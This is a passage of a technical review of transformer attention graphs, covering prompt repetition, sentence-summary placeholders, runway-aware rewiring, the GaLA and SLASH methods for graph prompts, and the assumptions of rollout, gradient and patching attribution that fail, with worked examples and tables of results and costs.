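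Repetition does not always help. When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, repetition produced 5 gains, 1 loss and 22 ties. They point out that written reasoning often begins by restating the question, which already provides a second copy. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found mixed results even without a change in reasoning. In Qwen2.5-3B, repetition raised the average over seven benchmarks from 66.9 to 68.5 per cent, but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62.5 to 60.3. It also lowered Gemma 4's MMLU score from 74.0 to 72.9. On long-text tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, repetition added 1.5 points at 4,000 tokens and 2.3 at 8,000, but nothing at 16,000.

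Widjaja and colleagues therefore repeated only the 15 per cent of tokens that are hardest to predict from the preceding text. This kept most of the average gain (68.3) and raised the MMLU score to 63.2. Repeating random tokens helped much less. However, the method introduces the repeated tokens with the words "Pay attention to these key tokens", so this emphasis may explain part of the gain.

More copies are not always better. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a single word up to 30 times, then measured how likely each of 13 models was to produce it in a new sentence. In every model, the probability was lower after 30 copies than at its peak, by 14 to 73 per cent on average. The experiment tested single words, not whole prompts.

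### Adding summaries of later sentences

Repeating a long document takes a lot of compute. An earlier method, token prepending, instead copies the last token's state to a placeholder at the start of the text before each new layer. Every token can then attend to a summary of the whole text, but that summary has to fit into one state. Ding and colleagues' hierarchical token prepending uses one summary per sentence. It copies the state of each sentence's last token to a placeholder before that sentence and to another at the start of the document, so in the next layer, tokens in the first sentence can attend to a summary of the tenth.

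If a single summary is a bottleneck, it should hurt retrieval more in longer documents, and using several summaries should remove the harm. The table gives average retrieval scores (out of 100) on four collections of long documents, with the documents cut off at two lengths.

| Method | Mistral 7B, 512 tokens | Mistral 7B, 8,192 tokens | Gemma 2 9B, 512 tokens | Gemma 2 9B, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
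| No change | 16.6 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 34.5 |
| One summary | 18.0 | 26.9 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| One summary per sentence | 19.3 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 35.7 |
| Repeated input | 19.0 | 23.8 | 12.9 | 15.4 |

Gemma 2 fits the prediction very well. The single summary makes no difference at 512 tokens but nearly halves the score at 8,192. Sentence summaries avoid the loss. Mistral doesn't fit, because the single summary does no harm at either length.

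All the methods in the table average the final states of many tokens instead of using only the last token's. This choice affects the score more than the summaries do. On seven collections of shorter documents, Mistral's average score was 2.4 with the last token and 20.3 with the average of all tokens. Sentence summaries raised it to 24.8.

Ding and colleagues explain the advantage of averaging with a bound on sensitivity. Let $P$ be the rollout matrix with residual connections, and $K$ a constant that depends on depth. An embedding taken from the last of $n$ tokens has a sensitivity to input token $i$ of at most $K P_{ni}$, whereas an average over all tokens has a limit of

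$$\frac{K}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} P_{ji}$$

They argue that averaging is more robust because it uses a whole column of the matrix. But each row of $P$ sums to 1, so the limits for all input tokens add up to $K$ in both cases, and averaging only redistributes that total. In the three-token example with two layers and half of the weight on the residual connection, averaging favours the first token, changing the shares from 32, 24 and 44 per cent to 59, 27 and 15 per cent.

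A simpler explanation is that training prepares the last token's state to predict the next word rather than summarise a document. Prompting Gemma 2 for a one-word summary made the last token far more useful. This prompt combined with a single summary placeholder scored 27.4 on the shorter documents, compared with 25.9 for sentence summaries with averaging.

Sentence summaries also improved NV-Embed, a fine-tuned embedding model, by 1.6 to 2.2 points on three collections. NV-Embed has bidirectional attention, so its early tokens can already attend to later ones, and the gain can't come from making that possible. The method scored only 53.6 on sentence-similarity tasks, compared with 64.5 for repeated input.

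### Reducing redundant routes

In *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, Lee and Clark (2026) changed the attention formula and trained new models with it. They separated the direct edge between two tokens from the indirect paths through the tokens in between, which they call the runway. An attention weight controls the direct edge, but lowering it doesn't remove information that has already reached the tokens in between.

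Lee and Clark show that attention can't filter out information that all the tokens share. If the states of all earlier tokens contain the same extra vector, it adds the same amount to every attention score. This doesn't change the softmax weights, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same weights as 7, 6 and 5. Because the weights sum to 1, the head passes on the shared vector in full. Lee and Clark call the resulting build-up of redundant information a runway cascade. The algebra is correct, but shared information need not be redundant, since it could be the topic of the text. The feed-forward networks and normalisation, which the proof leaves out, could also remove it.

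Their remedy lowers the weight that token $i$ gives to an earlier token $j$ if $j$ resembles the token just before $i$. They use the preceding token as a summary of what has already arrived along the runway. With value vectors $v$ from one of the heads,

$$r_{ij} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{v_{i-1}\cdot v_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \hat a_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,(1-r_{ij})}{\sum_{k\le i} a_{ik}\,(1-r_{ik})}$$

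The sigmoid function turns the similarity into a number between 0 and 1. $r$ is set to 0 for the token itself, its predecessor and the first token of the text. Suppose token 4 gives weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 to tokens 1 to 4, and $r$ is 0.8 for token 2. Token 2's weight shrinks to 0.06, and dividing all four weights by their sum gives 0.53, 0.08, 0.13 and 0.26. If the first token is an attention sink, the sink becomes stronger.

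Lee and Clark trained standard and rewired models of five sizes, from 51 to 757 million parameters, on 20 billion tokens each. The models in the table were trained on texts of 1,024 tokens.

| Test | Standard | Rewired |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on web text, 124 million parameters | 3.255 | 3.238 |
| Loss on web text, 757 million parameters | 2.905 | 2.894 |
| Loss on books, 1,024 tokens | 4.30 | 4.26 |
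| Loss on books, 2,048 tokens | 5.58 | 5.34 |
| Loss on books, 4,096 tokens | 7.07 | 6.80 |
| Finding a 5-digit number in 1,280 tokens, 458 million parameters | Under 20% | Over 60% |

Rewiring yields small gains at the training length. On longer texts, both models get much worse, but the rewired one does so more slowly. Standard models needed about 150 million more parameters to match the rewired models on texts of 2,048 tokens. In the number-finding task at 1,216 tokens, the standard model had a U-shaped accuracy curve and the rewired model did not. On five reasoning benchmarks, the largest rewired model gained 0.1 to 1.5 points on four and lost 0.9 on the fifth.

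Longer texts have longer runways, so larger gains there fit the theory. They also fit a simpler explanation. A model trained on 1,024 tokens has never encountered greater distances, and the rewiring usually reduces attention to distant tokens most. Lee and Clark tested whether a plain distance penalty would do as well by training models with ALiBi, which reached a slightly higher loss than the rewired models. But they made this comparison at the training length, not on the longer texts where a distance penalty would be most likely to explain the gain. (For the 124-million-parameter model, the paper also gives two different rewired losses, 3.238 and 3.195, which makes the size of the advantage uncertain.)

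Similar value vectors are also weak evidence that information has travelled along indirect paths. Two occurrences of "the" may have similar value vectors because they are the same word. Shuffling the values of $r$ among tokens at similar distances would show whether redundancy matters. Lee and Clark found that the rewired model kept tokens' states more distinct in its early and middle layers, which is evidence of less mixing but not of greater sensitivity to distant tokens.

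### Prompts that describe a graph

Some prompts contain a graph of their own, such as a list of papers and the papers they cite. Researchers then know which parts of the prompt belong together, so they can adjust attention to match without retraining the model.

A list can't keep all neighbours close together. If one node has 19 neighbours, at least one neighbour must be ten places away from it in any order. Loveland, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*, calculate what this distance does under RoPE. If the match between a query and a key is spread evenly over RoPE's rotation speeds, the fraction of their expected score that survives at a distance of $\delta$ tokens is about

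$$1-\frac{\ln\delta+0.577}{\ln b}$$

where $b$ is a constant of RoPE, here 10,000. The fraction is 0.51 at 50 tokens and 0.26 at 500. A model that relied mainly on the slow rotations would lose less.

The GaLA method adds a bonus to the attention score between tokens that belong to different nodes. The bonus is a strength $\lambda$ divided by the number of steps between the nodes in the graph. With $\lambda = 1$, the bonus multiplies the attention weight before normalisation by 2.7 if the nodes are direct neighbours and by 1.6 if they are two steps apart.

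In a test where the model had to find the most common label among a node's neighbours, GaLA raised Ministral 3B's accuracy from 69.3 to 87.9 per cent on one citation graph. Qwen2.5-3B improved from 83.3 to 90.4 per cent, and the larger Qwen2.5-7B only from 92.4 to 93.2. When the models classified real papers from their text and citations, the largest gain was 5 points, and Ministral lost 1.8 points on one dataset.

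Giving the bonus to randomly chosen heads worked nearly as well as choosing the best heads (87.8 against 90.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B). Correcting for distance may also not be the bonus's only effect. All the nodes in a prompt lie within two steps of the node in question, so any two are at most four steps apart and every pair gets at least a quarter of the full bonus. GaLA therefore moves attention towards the whole graph description and away from everything else, including the attention sink. Giving the same bonuses to a scrambled graph would separate this general shift from the correction for distance.

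In *SLASH the Sink*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found heads in the middle layers that link the edges listed for the same node, although most of the attention in these heads goes to the first token, the sink. Their method, SLASH, multiplies the sink's weight by a factor $\gamma$ and shares the weight removed among the other tokens in proportion to their weights. With $\gamma = 0.5$, weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Unlike GaLA, SLASH adds no information about the graph while the model is answering.

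With SLASH, average accuracy on nine graph problems rose from 28 to 35 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 17 to 37 per cent in Qwen3-8B. Models already fine-tuned on such problems hardly changed. Some of the gains probably have little to do with graphs. On a yes-or-no question about whether a molecule acts against HIV, Qwen3-8B went from 0.3 to 67 per cent. Three other models scored exactly 93.2 per cent with and without SLASH, and a fine-tuned one scored 6.8. These are the two scores a model could get by always giving the same answer. Qwen3-8B's initial 0.3 per cent is lower than either, so it must usually have failed to give a valid answer.

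The results also depend on which heads are changed. When Liu and colleagues changed only the heads they had identified as tracking the graph, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at detecting cycles fell from 40 to 14 per cent. Changing every head in the same layers raised it to 91 per cent, and changing every head in the model raised it to 81 per cent. On a sentiment task where the graph was largely irrelevant, SLASH lowered Llama's accuracy by 5.5 points but raised Qwen's by 10. A strong sink can evidently be harmful for some prompts, but the evidence that it specifically suppresses graph structure is weak. The best $\gamma$ also varies by model and task, which fits the view that sinks are useful and shouldn't be removed entirely.

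### Costs and adoption

| Method | What it requires | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the prompt | Nothing | Twice the stored tokens and about twice the computation to read the prompt |
| Repeating 15% of tokens | A small selector trained for each model | 19% more stored tokens, 60% more computation to read the prompt |
| Sentence summaries | Access to internal states | 10–18% more memory, 8–20% more time on short documents |
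| Runway-aware rewiring | Training a new model | 31% slower training, 10% slower inference, 14% more memory |
| GaLA | Access to attention scores and the graph | 18% more time in one test, including calibration |
| SLASH | Access to attention weights | Calibration for each model and task |

Repeating a prompt quadruples the computation for attention but only doubles the rest of the model's computation, which is the larger share for short prompts. A model reads a prompt in parallel and writes its answer one token at a time, so Leviathan and colleagues measured no extra delay except in Claude models with very long requests. Lee and Clark compared their models with a standard transformer that didn't use the fast attention software common in large-scale training. They explain how to add the rewiring to such software but haven't built it, so the slowdown in practice is unknown.

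None of these papers reports that a leading model uses its method. Companies publish little about the attention layers of their best models, so some may use these methods privately. Prompt repetition is the easiest method to adopt, since any user can do it, but it helps least with models that reason before answering. Leviathan and colleagues observe that models trained to reason often learn to repeat parts of the request without being told to. Developers alter the attention graph in released models mainly to save memory and computation. Gemma 4, for example, alternates layers that attend to the whole text with layers that attend only to a sliding window, which removes routes instead of adding them.

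## Where do the method's assumptions fail?

The usual graph scores assume that every earlier token has an edge to the last token in every layer, but Gemma 4's sliding-window layers break this assumption. Rollout and related scores also hold the attention weights fixed, average the heads, count every contribution as positive, leave out parts of each layer, and assume that a position keeps representing the same word. No trained transformer fully satisfies these assumptions, so the important questions are how large the errors are and how hard they are to remove.

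### Frozen attention weights

Changing a token changes its query and key as well as its value, so it also changes the attention weights. Suppose two tokens have states $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, and every learned matrix equals 1, so that each token's query, key and value equal its state. Token 2's attention scores are then 2 for token 1 and 4 for itself. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.12 and 0.88, and the head's output for token 2 is 1.88.

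If $x_1$ is raised to 1.1 with the attention weights frozen, the output rises by 0.012. When the weights are allowed to change, token 2 also attends more to token 1, whose value is still the lower of the two, so the output falls by 0.008.

Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, give the general formula. For one head, the effect of token $s$ on the output $F_t$ for token $t$ is

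$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_s} = \underbrace{a_{ts}W_{VO}}_{\text{value}} + \underbrace{a_{ts}W_{VO}(x_s-\mu_t)(W_{QK}^{T}x_t)^{T}}_{\text{key}} + \underbrace{[s=t]\,W_{VO}\Sigma_t W_{QK}^{T}}_{\text{query}}$$

$W_{VO}$ combines the value and output matrices, and $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. $\mu_t$ is the attention-weighted average of the states that token $t$ reads, and $\Sigma_t$ is their covariance. The bracket $[s=t]$ is 1 when $s$ and $t$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. Frozen attention keeps only the value part. For the two tokens above, the parts are:

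| Token changed | Value part | Key part | Query part | Total effect on token 2's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | −0.210 | 0 | −0.091 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 1.196 |

A small change to token 2 shrinks to 88 per cent of its size when the attention weights are frozen but grows to 120 per cent when they respond. Do and Thai looked for such reversals in four small language models and found some in each. At one position in GPT-2 Medium, they identified a 47-dimensional subspace in which every change behaves this way. A random search of the full space found no reversals, so they are rare among arbitrary changes. It is unknown how often the changes that earlier layers make fall into this subspace.

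*AlphaToken* (2026) justifies dropping the query-key part by pointing to its factor of $1/\sqrt{d_h}$, but that factor offsets the growth of dot products with vector dimension and doesn't guarantee that the part is small. Chowdhury shows that the part vanishes when the weights are random, but in his training run it became active within about 50 steps. In the training runs in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026), at least half of the sampled attention rows stayed almost as sensitive to changes in their scores as softmax allows, even as attention became more concentrated.

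Passing relevance back through the softmax doesn't always help, though. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested two forms of relevance propagation on BERT. One treats the attention weights as constants, and the other, AttnLRP, passes relevance back through a linear approximation of the softmax. On two collections of film reviews, treating the weights as constants gave results that agreed better with the effect of removing each word. It helped most in the middle and late layers.

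The two-token example suggests why. The derivative is correct for tiny changes, but replacing a word is a large change. Changing $x_1$ from 1 to 3 raises the output from 1.88 to 2.88. The prediction with frozen weights is 2.12, while the prediction from the full derivative is 1.70, which is further off and in the wrong direction.

For sensitivity, the sum over routes survives if each edge gets the size of its full derivative. Hankemeier and Schilling (2026), in *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention*, point out that Barbero and colleagues neglect the key and query parts, and they derive a one-layer bound that includes them. For two different tokens, it replaces the edge weight $a_{ts}\|W_V\|$ with

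$$a_{ts}\left(\|W_V\| + \frac{\|v_s - h_t\|\,\|W_K^{T}q_t\|}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where $h_t$ is the head's weighted sum of value vectors. A forward pass supplies all of these quantities. For predicting replacements, better edges brought no gain: Jin and colleagues ran RIFT with full local derivatives on two sets of prompts, and its correlations were 0.51 and 0.60, compared with 0.53 and 0.63 for plain attention weights.

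### Averaged heads

If one of 16 heads gives the answer token a weight of 0.9 and the others give it none, averaging across the heads reduces that weight to about 0.06. A comma that gets 0.1 from every head would then rank above the answer token.

Averaging can also create routes that carry no information. Elhage and colleagues observe that each head works with a small part of the state, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and that heads can easily write to parts that don't overlap. Suppose a model has two layers with two heads each. One head in the first layer copies token 1 into the first half of token 2's state, and one head in the second layer reads only the second half of that state and passes it to token 3. If both heads use a weight of 1 and the other two attend elsewhere, the averaged graph has a route from token 1 to token 3 with a weight of 1/4, even though no information about token 1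 reaches token 3.

Separate edges for each head, as in Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes, prevent the first error. To prevent the second, the graph must also record which part of a state each head reads. A simpler option is to weight the heads before adding them up. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) measured how much each head writes in 67 open models, using attention multiplied by the length of the value vectors. The heads' shares had an average correlation of 0.95 between documents, so one set of head weights per model might work for every prompt. But a head can write a lot without affecting the answer, so head weights learned from experiments on the model are safer.

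### Contributions that cancel

If one head adds the vector (3, 1) to the last token's state and another adds (−3, −1), the two contributions cancel. But their edges still total about 6.3 in a graph that measures edges by vector length.

Maiorca and colleagues measured cancellation between the heads of a layer. In four trained models, the heads' combined derivative was only 22 to 39 per cent as large as the sum of their separate sizes. Most of this gap would exist even if the heads were perpendicular, because vectors at right angles add up to less than the sum of their lengths. Perpendicular heads would have given 26 to 42 per cent, and heads that oppose each other reduced the total by only a further 3 to 17 per cent. Cancellation within a layer also does little harm to rankings of the source tokens, since ranking them by the sum of the separate sizes gave nearly the same order as ranking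 them by the combined derivative, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98.

Value vectors from different tokens can also cancel each other. *Contribution Weights* reports that an attention sink's value vector tends to point away from the values of the other tokens. Suppose the others have an average value of 2 and the sink has a value of −0.5. If the sink gets 80 per cent of the attention, the output is $0.8 \times (-0.5) + 0.2 \times 2 = 0$. The head adds nothing to the state, but rollout still divides the full weight between the sink and the other tokens. To avoid this, a method has to add the vectors before measuring their length, so it must carry a vector or matrix along each route instead of a single number.

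### Feed-forward networks and normalisation

Feed-forward networks and normalisation steps work on one token at a time, so leaving them out of the graph removes no edges between tokens, but they do change what the edges carry. Consider a neuron that outputs $\max(0, x-1)$, and let two tokens each add 0.8 to $x$. Together they produce an output of 0.6, but either one alone produces 0. Removing either token therefore lowers the output by 0.6, and the two effects add up to twice the output. Giving each route a fixed weight cannot reproduce this behaviour.

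Normalisation divides a state by its length, so a change of length 1 becomes 0.1 in a state of length 10, but 0.0001 in a state of length 10,000. Chowdhury could treat this step as the same for every token because states in untrained models have similar lengths. In trained models, the first token's state can be thousands of times longer than the others, so routes that stay at position 1 through the middle layers carry far less sensitivity than their weights suggest. This error is one of the easier ones to reduce because a forward pass gives the length of every state.

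Maiorca and colleagues also measured the combined error of these simplifications in Qwen2.5-0.5B. For each token, they added up the attention it received across all heads, weighted by value-vector length, and compared this total with the size of the true derivative of the model's outputs. After they removed the effect of position, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.64 on 85 documents, or 0.53 without the value-vector weighting.

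Even this moderate agreement doesn't show that attention weights trace the routes information takes through a model. Maiorca and colleagues calculated the same derivative for four Mamba models, which have no attention. The results correlated at 0.42 to 0.47 with the average attention profile of the 67 models, compared with 0.50 for the derivative of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Some words help any good model to predict text, and those words tend to get more attention whatever route their information takes.

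### Does a position stand for a word?

Suppose each layer takes 10 per cent of every new state from other tokens. After seven layers, less than half of a token's state comes from its starting state, and after 28 layers only 5 per cent does. None of the lost share can return, because the causal mask prevents earlier tokens from receiving anything from later ones. But these shares of weight don't measure how much information survives. Elhage and colleagues expect that a state often holds information about other tokens in separate parts, so the original word may remain perfectly readable.

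Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, observed such mixing in small five-layer transformers trained on graph problems. When a model had to list the nodes of a triangle, its upper layers merged information about nodes 23 and 40 into the position of node 27. An attention edge that leaves this position in a late layer can therefore carry information about all three nodes.

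Rollout accounts for the mixing of tokens but assumes that every head reads the same blend. Suppose the state at position 2 comes 70 per cent from token 2 and 30 per cent from token 1, with each token's content stored in a separate part of the state. A head that reads only token 1's part passes on nothing about token 2, yet rollout gives token 1 only 30 per cent of the credit. Induction heads rely on this kind of separation. Their attention to "Curie" depends on the part of that token's state that records the previous word, "Marie".

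### Graphs built from similar states

Two papers from August 2026 include token states in the graph. *Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?* (Sayeedi, 2026) discards attention weights because sinks dominate them. It connects two tokens if the cosine similarity of their states exceeds a threshold, usually 0.81, then counts the steps between two distant words with unrelated meanings. In layer 2, there was never a path between the words. In deep layers, words with a path between them were usually three to five steps apart, which Sayeedi takes as proof that language models form "small-world" networks.

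The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. For the same layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B and the same threshold, the paper reports in one place that 7.5 per cent of word pairs were connected and in another that 92.4 per cent were. The distance between words probably doesn't explain the difference, since another test found that 88.6 per cent of pairs at least 250 tokens apart were connected.

Short paths can also arise when the words' meanings are unrelated. Suppose each state is the sum of a shared vector of length $c$ and a vector of length 1 that is unique to the token, with all these vectors at right angles to one another. The similarity of any two states is then $c^2/(c^2+1)$. When $c$ is above 2.07, this exceeds 0.81 and every pair of tokens is one step apart. States in deep layers do tend to point in similar directions, as Sayeedi notes. Similarity is also symmetric, so a path can run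 through later tokens that the causal mask blocks.

Sayeedi's hallucination detector reached an AUROC of 0.89, but the test compared prompts that contained the answer with prompts that didn't. The detector may therefore have detected whether the prompt contained the answer rather than whether the model hallucinated.

*A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) keeps the attention weights as edges and treats the hidden states as signals on the nodes. In its diagrams of number sequences, attention determines the tokens' positions and the hidden states determine their colours. This separates which tokens exchange information from what their states contain.

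### Text that the model writes

Most graph analyses cover only the prompt. If a model reads 250 tokens and then writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the edges between prompt tokens make up 0.06 per cent of the edges in each layer with full attention.

The attention matrices are easy to extend to the text the model writes, but the resulting graph still lacks one link. The model uses the final state at one position to choose a token, and that token becomes the starting state at the next position. No attention edge represents this choice. Suppose an answer gets 0.9 of its weight from "57", a total the model wrote earlier, and only 0.02 directly from a number in the prompt. If "57" got 0.8 of its weight from that number, adding the missing link raises the number's score from 0.02 to $0.02 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.74$. GraphGhost's tracing adds such links.

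Gradients don't bridge this gap either. A tiny change to the prompt usually doesn't change the written "57", so the derivative through it is zero, even though replacing the number in the prompt would change the total. An experiment has to let the model rewrite its reasoning after the replacement, because keeping the old reasoning measures only the direct effect. If the model picks its tokens at random, the experiment also needs several runs for each version of the prompt.

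### Newer architectures

*LLMs are complicated now* (Barber, 2026) lists compressed, sparse, linear and sliding-window attention among the variants in current models, and some of these models also route information selectively through the residual stream. Each of these changes can alter the graph.

Wu and colleagues' proof that rollout weight converges to the first token assumes a minimum weight on every edge the mask allows. Sparse attention sets some weights to exactly zero, so the proof doesn't carry over directly when the remaining edges vary by prompt.

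Linear attention removes the softmax, so the multiplications can be done in either order. A program can compute a weight for every pair of tokens and apply the weights to the values, or it can add each token's key and value to a single running matrix that later tokens read. Both methods give the same output, but the first corresponds to a graph with direct edges between all pairs, and the second to a graph in which all information passes through one node of fixed size. Both methods have the same limit on capacity, but the first graph's edges don't show it.

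You et al. show that attribution scores can depend on choices such as the order of multiplication. AttnLRP splits credit equally between the two factors at each multiplication. For $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, multiplying 2 and 3 first gives the three numbers credits of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 and 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. Setting any of the numbers to zero lowers the result by 24 in either order.

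New residual designs change the edges between layers. Google Research's November 2026 post *Supercharging transformer residual connections* describes DeepCrossAttention, which uses learned weights to combine the outputs of several earlier layers. In the corresponding graph, edges can skip layers, and the convention of giving the residual connection half the weight no longer applies. RIFT would also favour routes that skip layers, because they have fewer resistances to add up.

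Derivatives remain well defined in all of these designs, so a graph of local derivatives is the most general replacement, but it takes much more computation. Maiorca and colleagues estimated the full derivative from random probes at a sample of positions, then switched to an approximation that needs less computation when they compared 16 models.

### Access to the weights

Even in an ordinary transformer, the attention weights may not be available. Fast attention software doesn't return them, as Jin and colleagues note, and storing them all would be impractical for long texts. A model with 28 layers and 16 heads per layer produces about 4.5 trillion weights for a text of 100,000 tokens, which take up about 9 terabytes at two bytes each. Averaging the heads in each layer would still leave 560 gigabytes.

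Some scores need only a small part of these matrices. RIFT's best route from the answer-bearing token nearly always went directly to the last position. The resistance of such a route depends only on the last token's attention weights and each token's weight on itself. Software could recompute these weights from the queries, keys and softmax denominators. For 100,000 tokens, there would be about 90 million weights over all heads and layers, or 180 megabytes. Rollout for the last token needs the full matrices, because its routes can pass through any pair of positions.

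### Activation patching and attribution graphs

Activation patching replaces an internal state and reruns the rest of the model. Later attention weights, feed-forward networks and normalisation steps can all change in response, and contributions cancel as they would in any other run. Patching therefore avoids most of the errors above, but it can miss heads that back each other up. If two heads supply the same information and the model needs only one, patching either alone does not change the output. The result also depends on the contrasting text used to produce the replacement state.

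Attribution graphs, as in GraphGhost and in Dai, Lo and colleagues' study, use features as nodes instead of whole states, so they can show which of the features stored at a position matter. They also include the feed-forward networks through transcoders, but transcoders only approximate those networks. The standard method also holds the attention weights and normalisation divisors fixed, so it can trace what an induction head copies from "Curie" but not why the head attended there.

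The table compares compute requirements for a 200-token prompt and a 28-layer model. The times for replacement and patching are estimates based on Jin and colleagues' measurements on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, where one forward pass took about 22 milliseconds. Running several passes at once would shorten these times.

| Method | What it captures | Cost after the first forward pass |
|---|---|---|
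| RIFT | The strongest route, with frozen and averaged weights | About 1 millisecond |
| Replacing every input token | Each token's full effect, but no routes | 200 passes, about 4 seconds |
| Patching every token's state in every layer | Where the states matter | 5,600 passes, about 2 minutes |
| Patching every edge between tokens | Which edges matter | About 560,000 passes, over 3 hours |
| Attribution graph | Features and the links between them, with frozen weights | 30 minutes to 3 hours for a whole answer in GraphGhost, plus training the transcoders |

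A gradient-based approximation makes patching much faster, but it can fail for large changes in the same way as the derivative in the two-token example. Using a graph score to choose which tokens to test also saves time. Replacing only RIFT's ten highest-ranked tokens would take about 0.2 seconds, but the list could omit a token that works mainly by changing attention weights.
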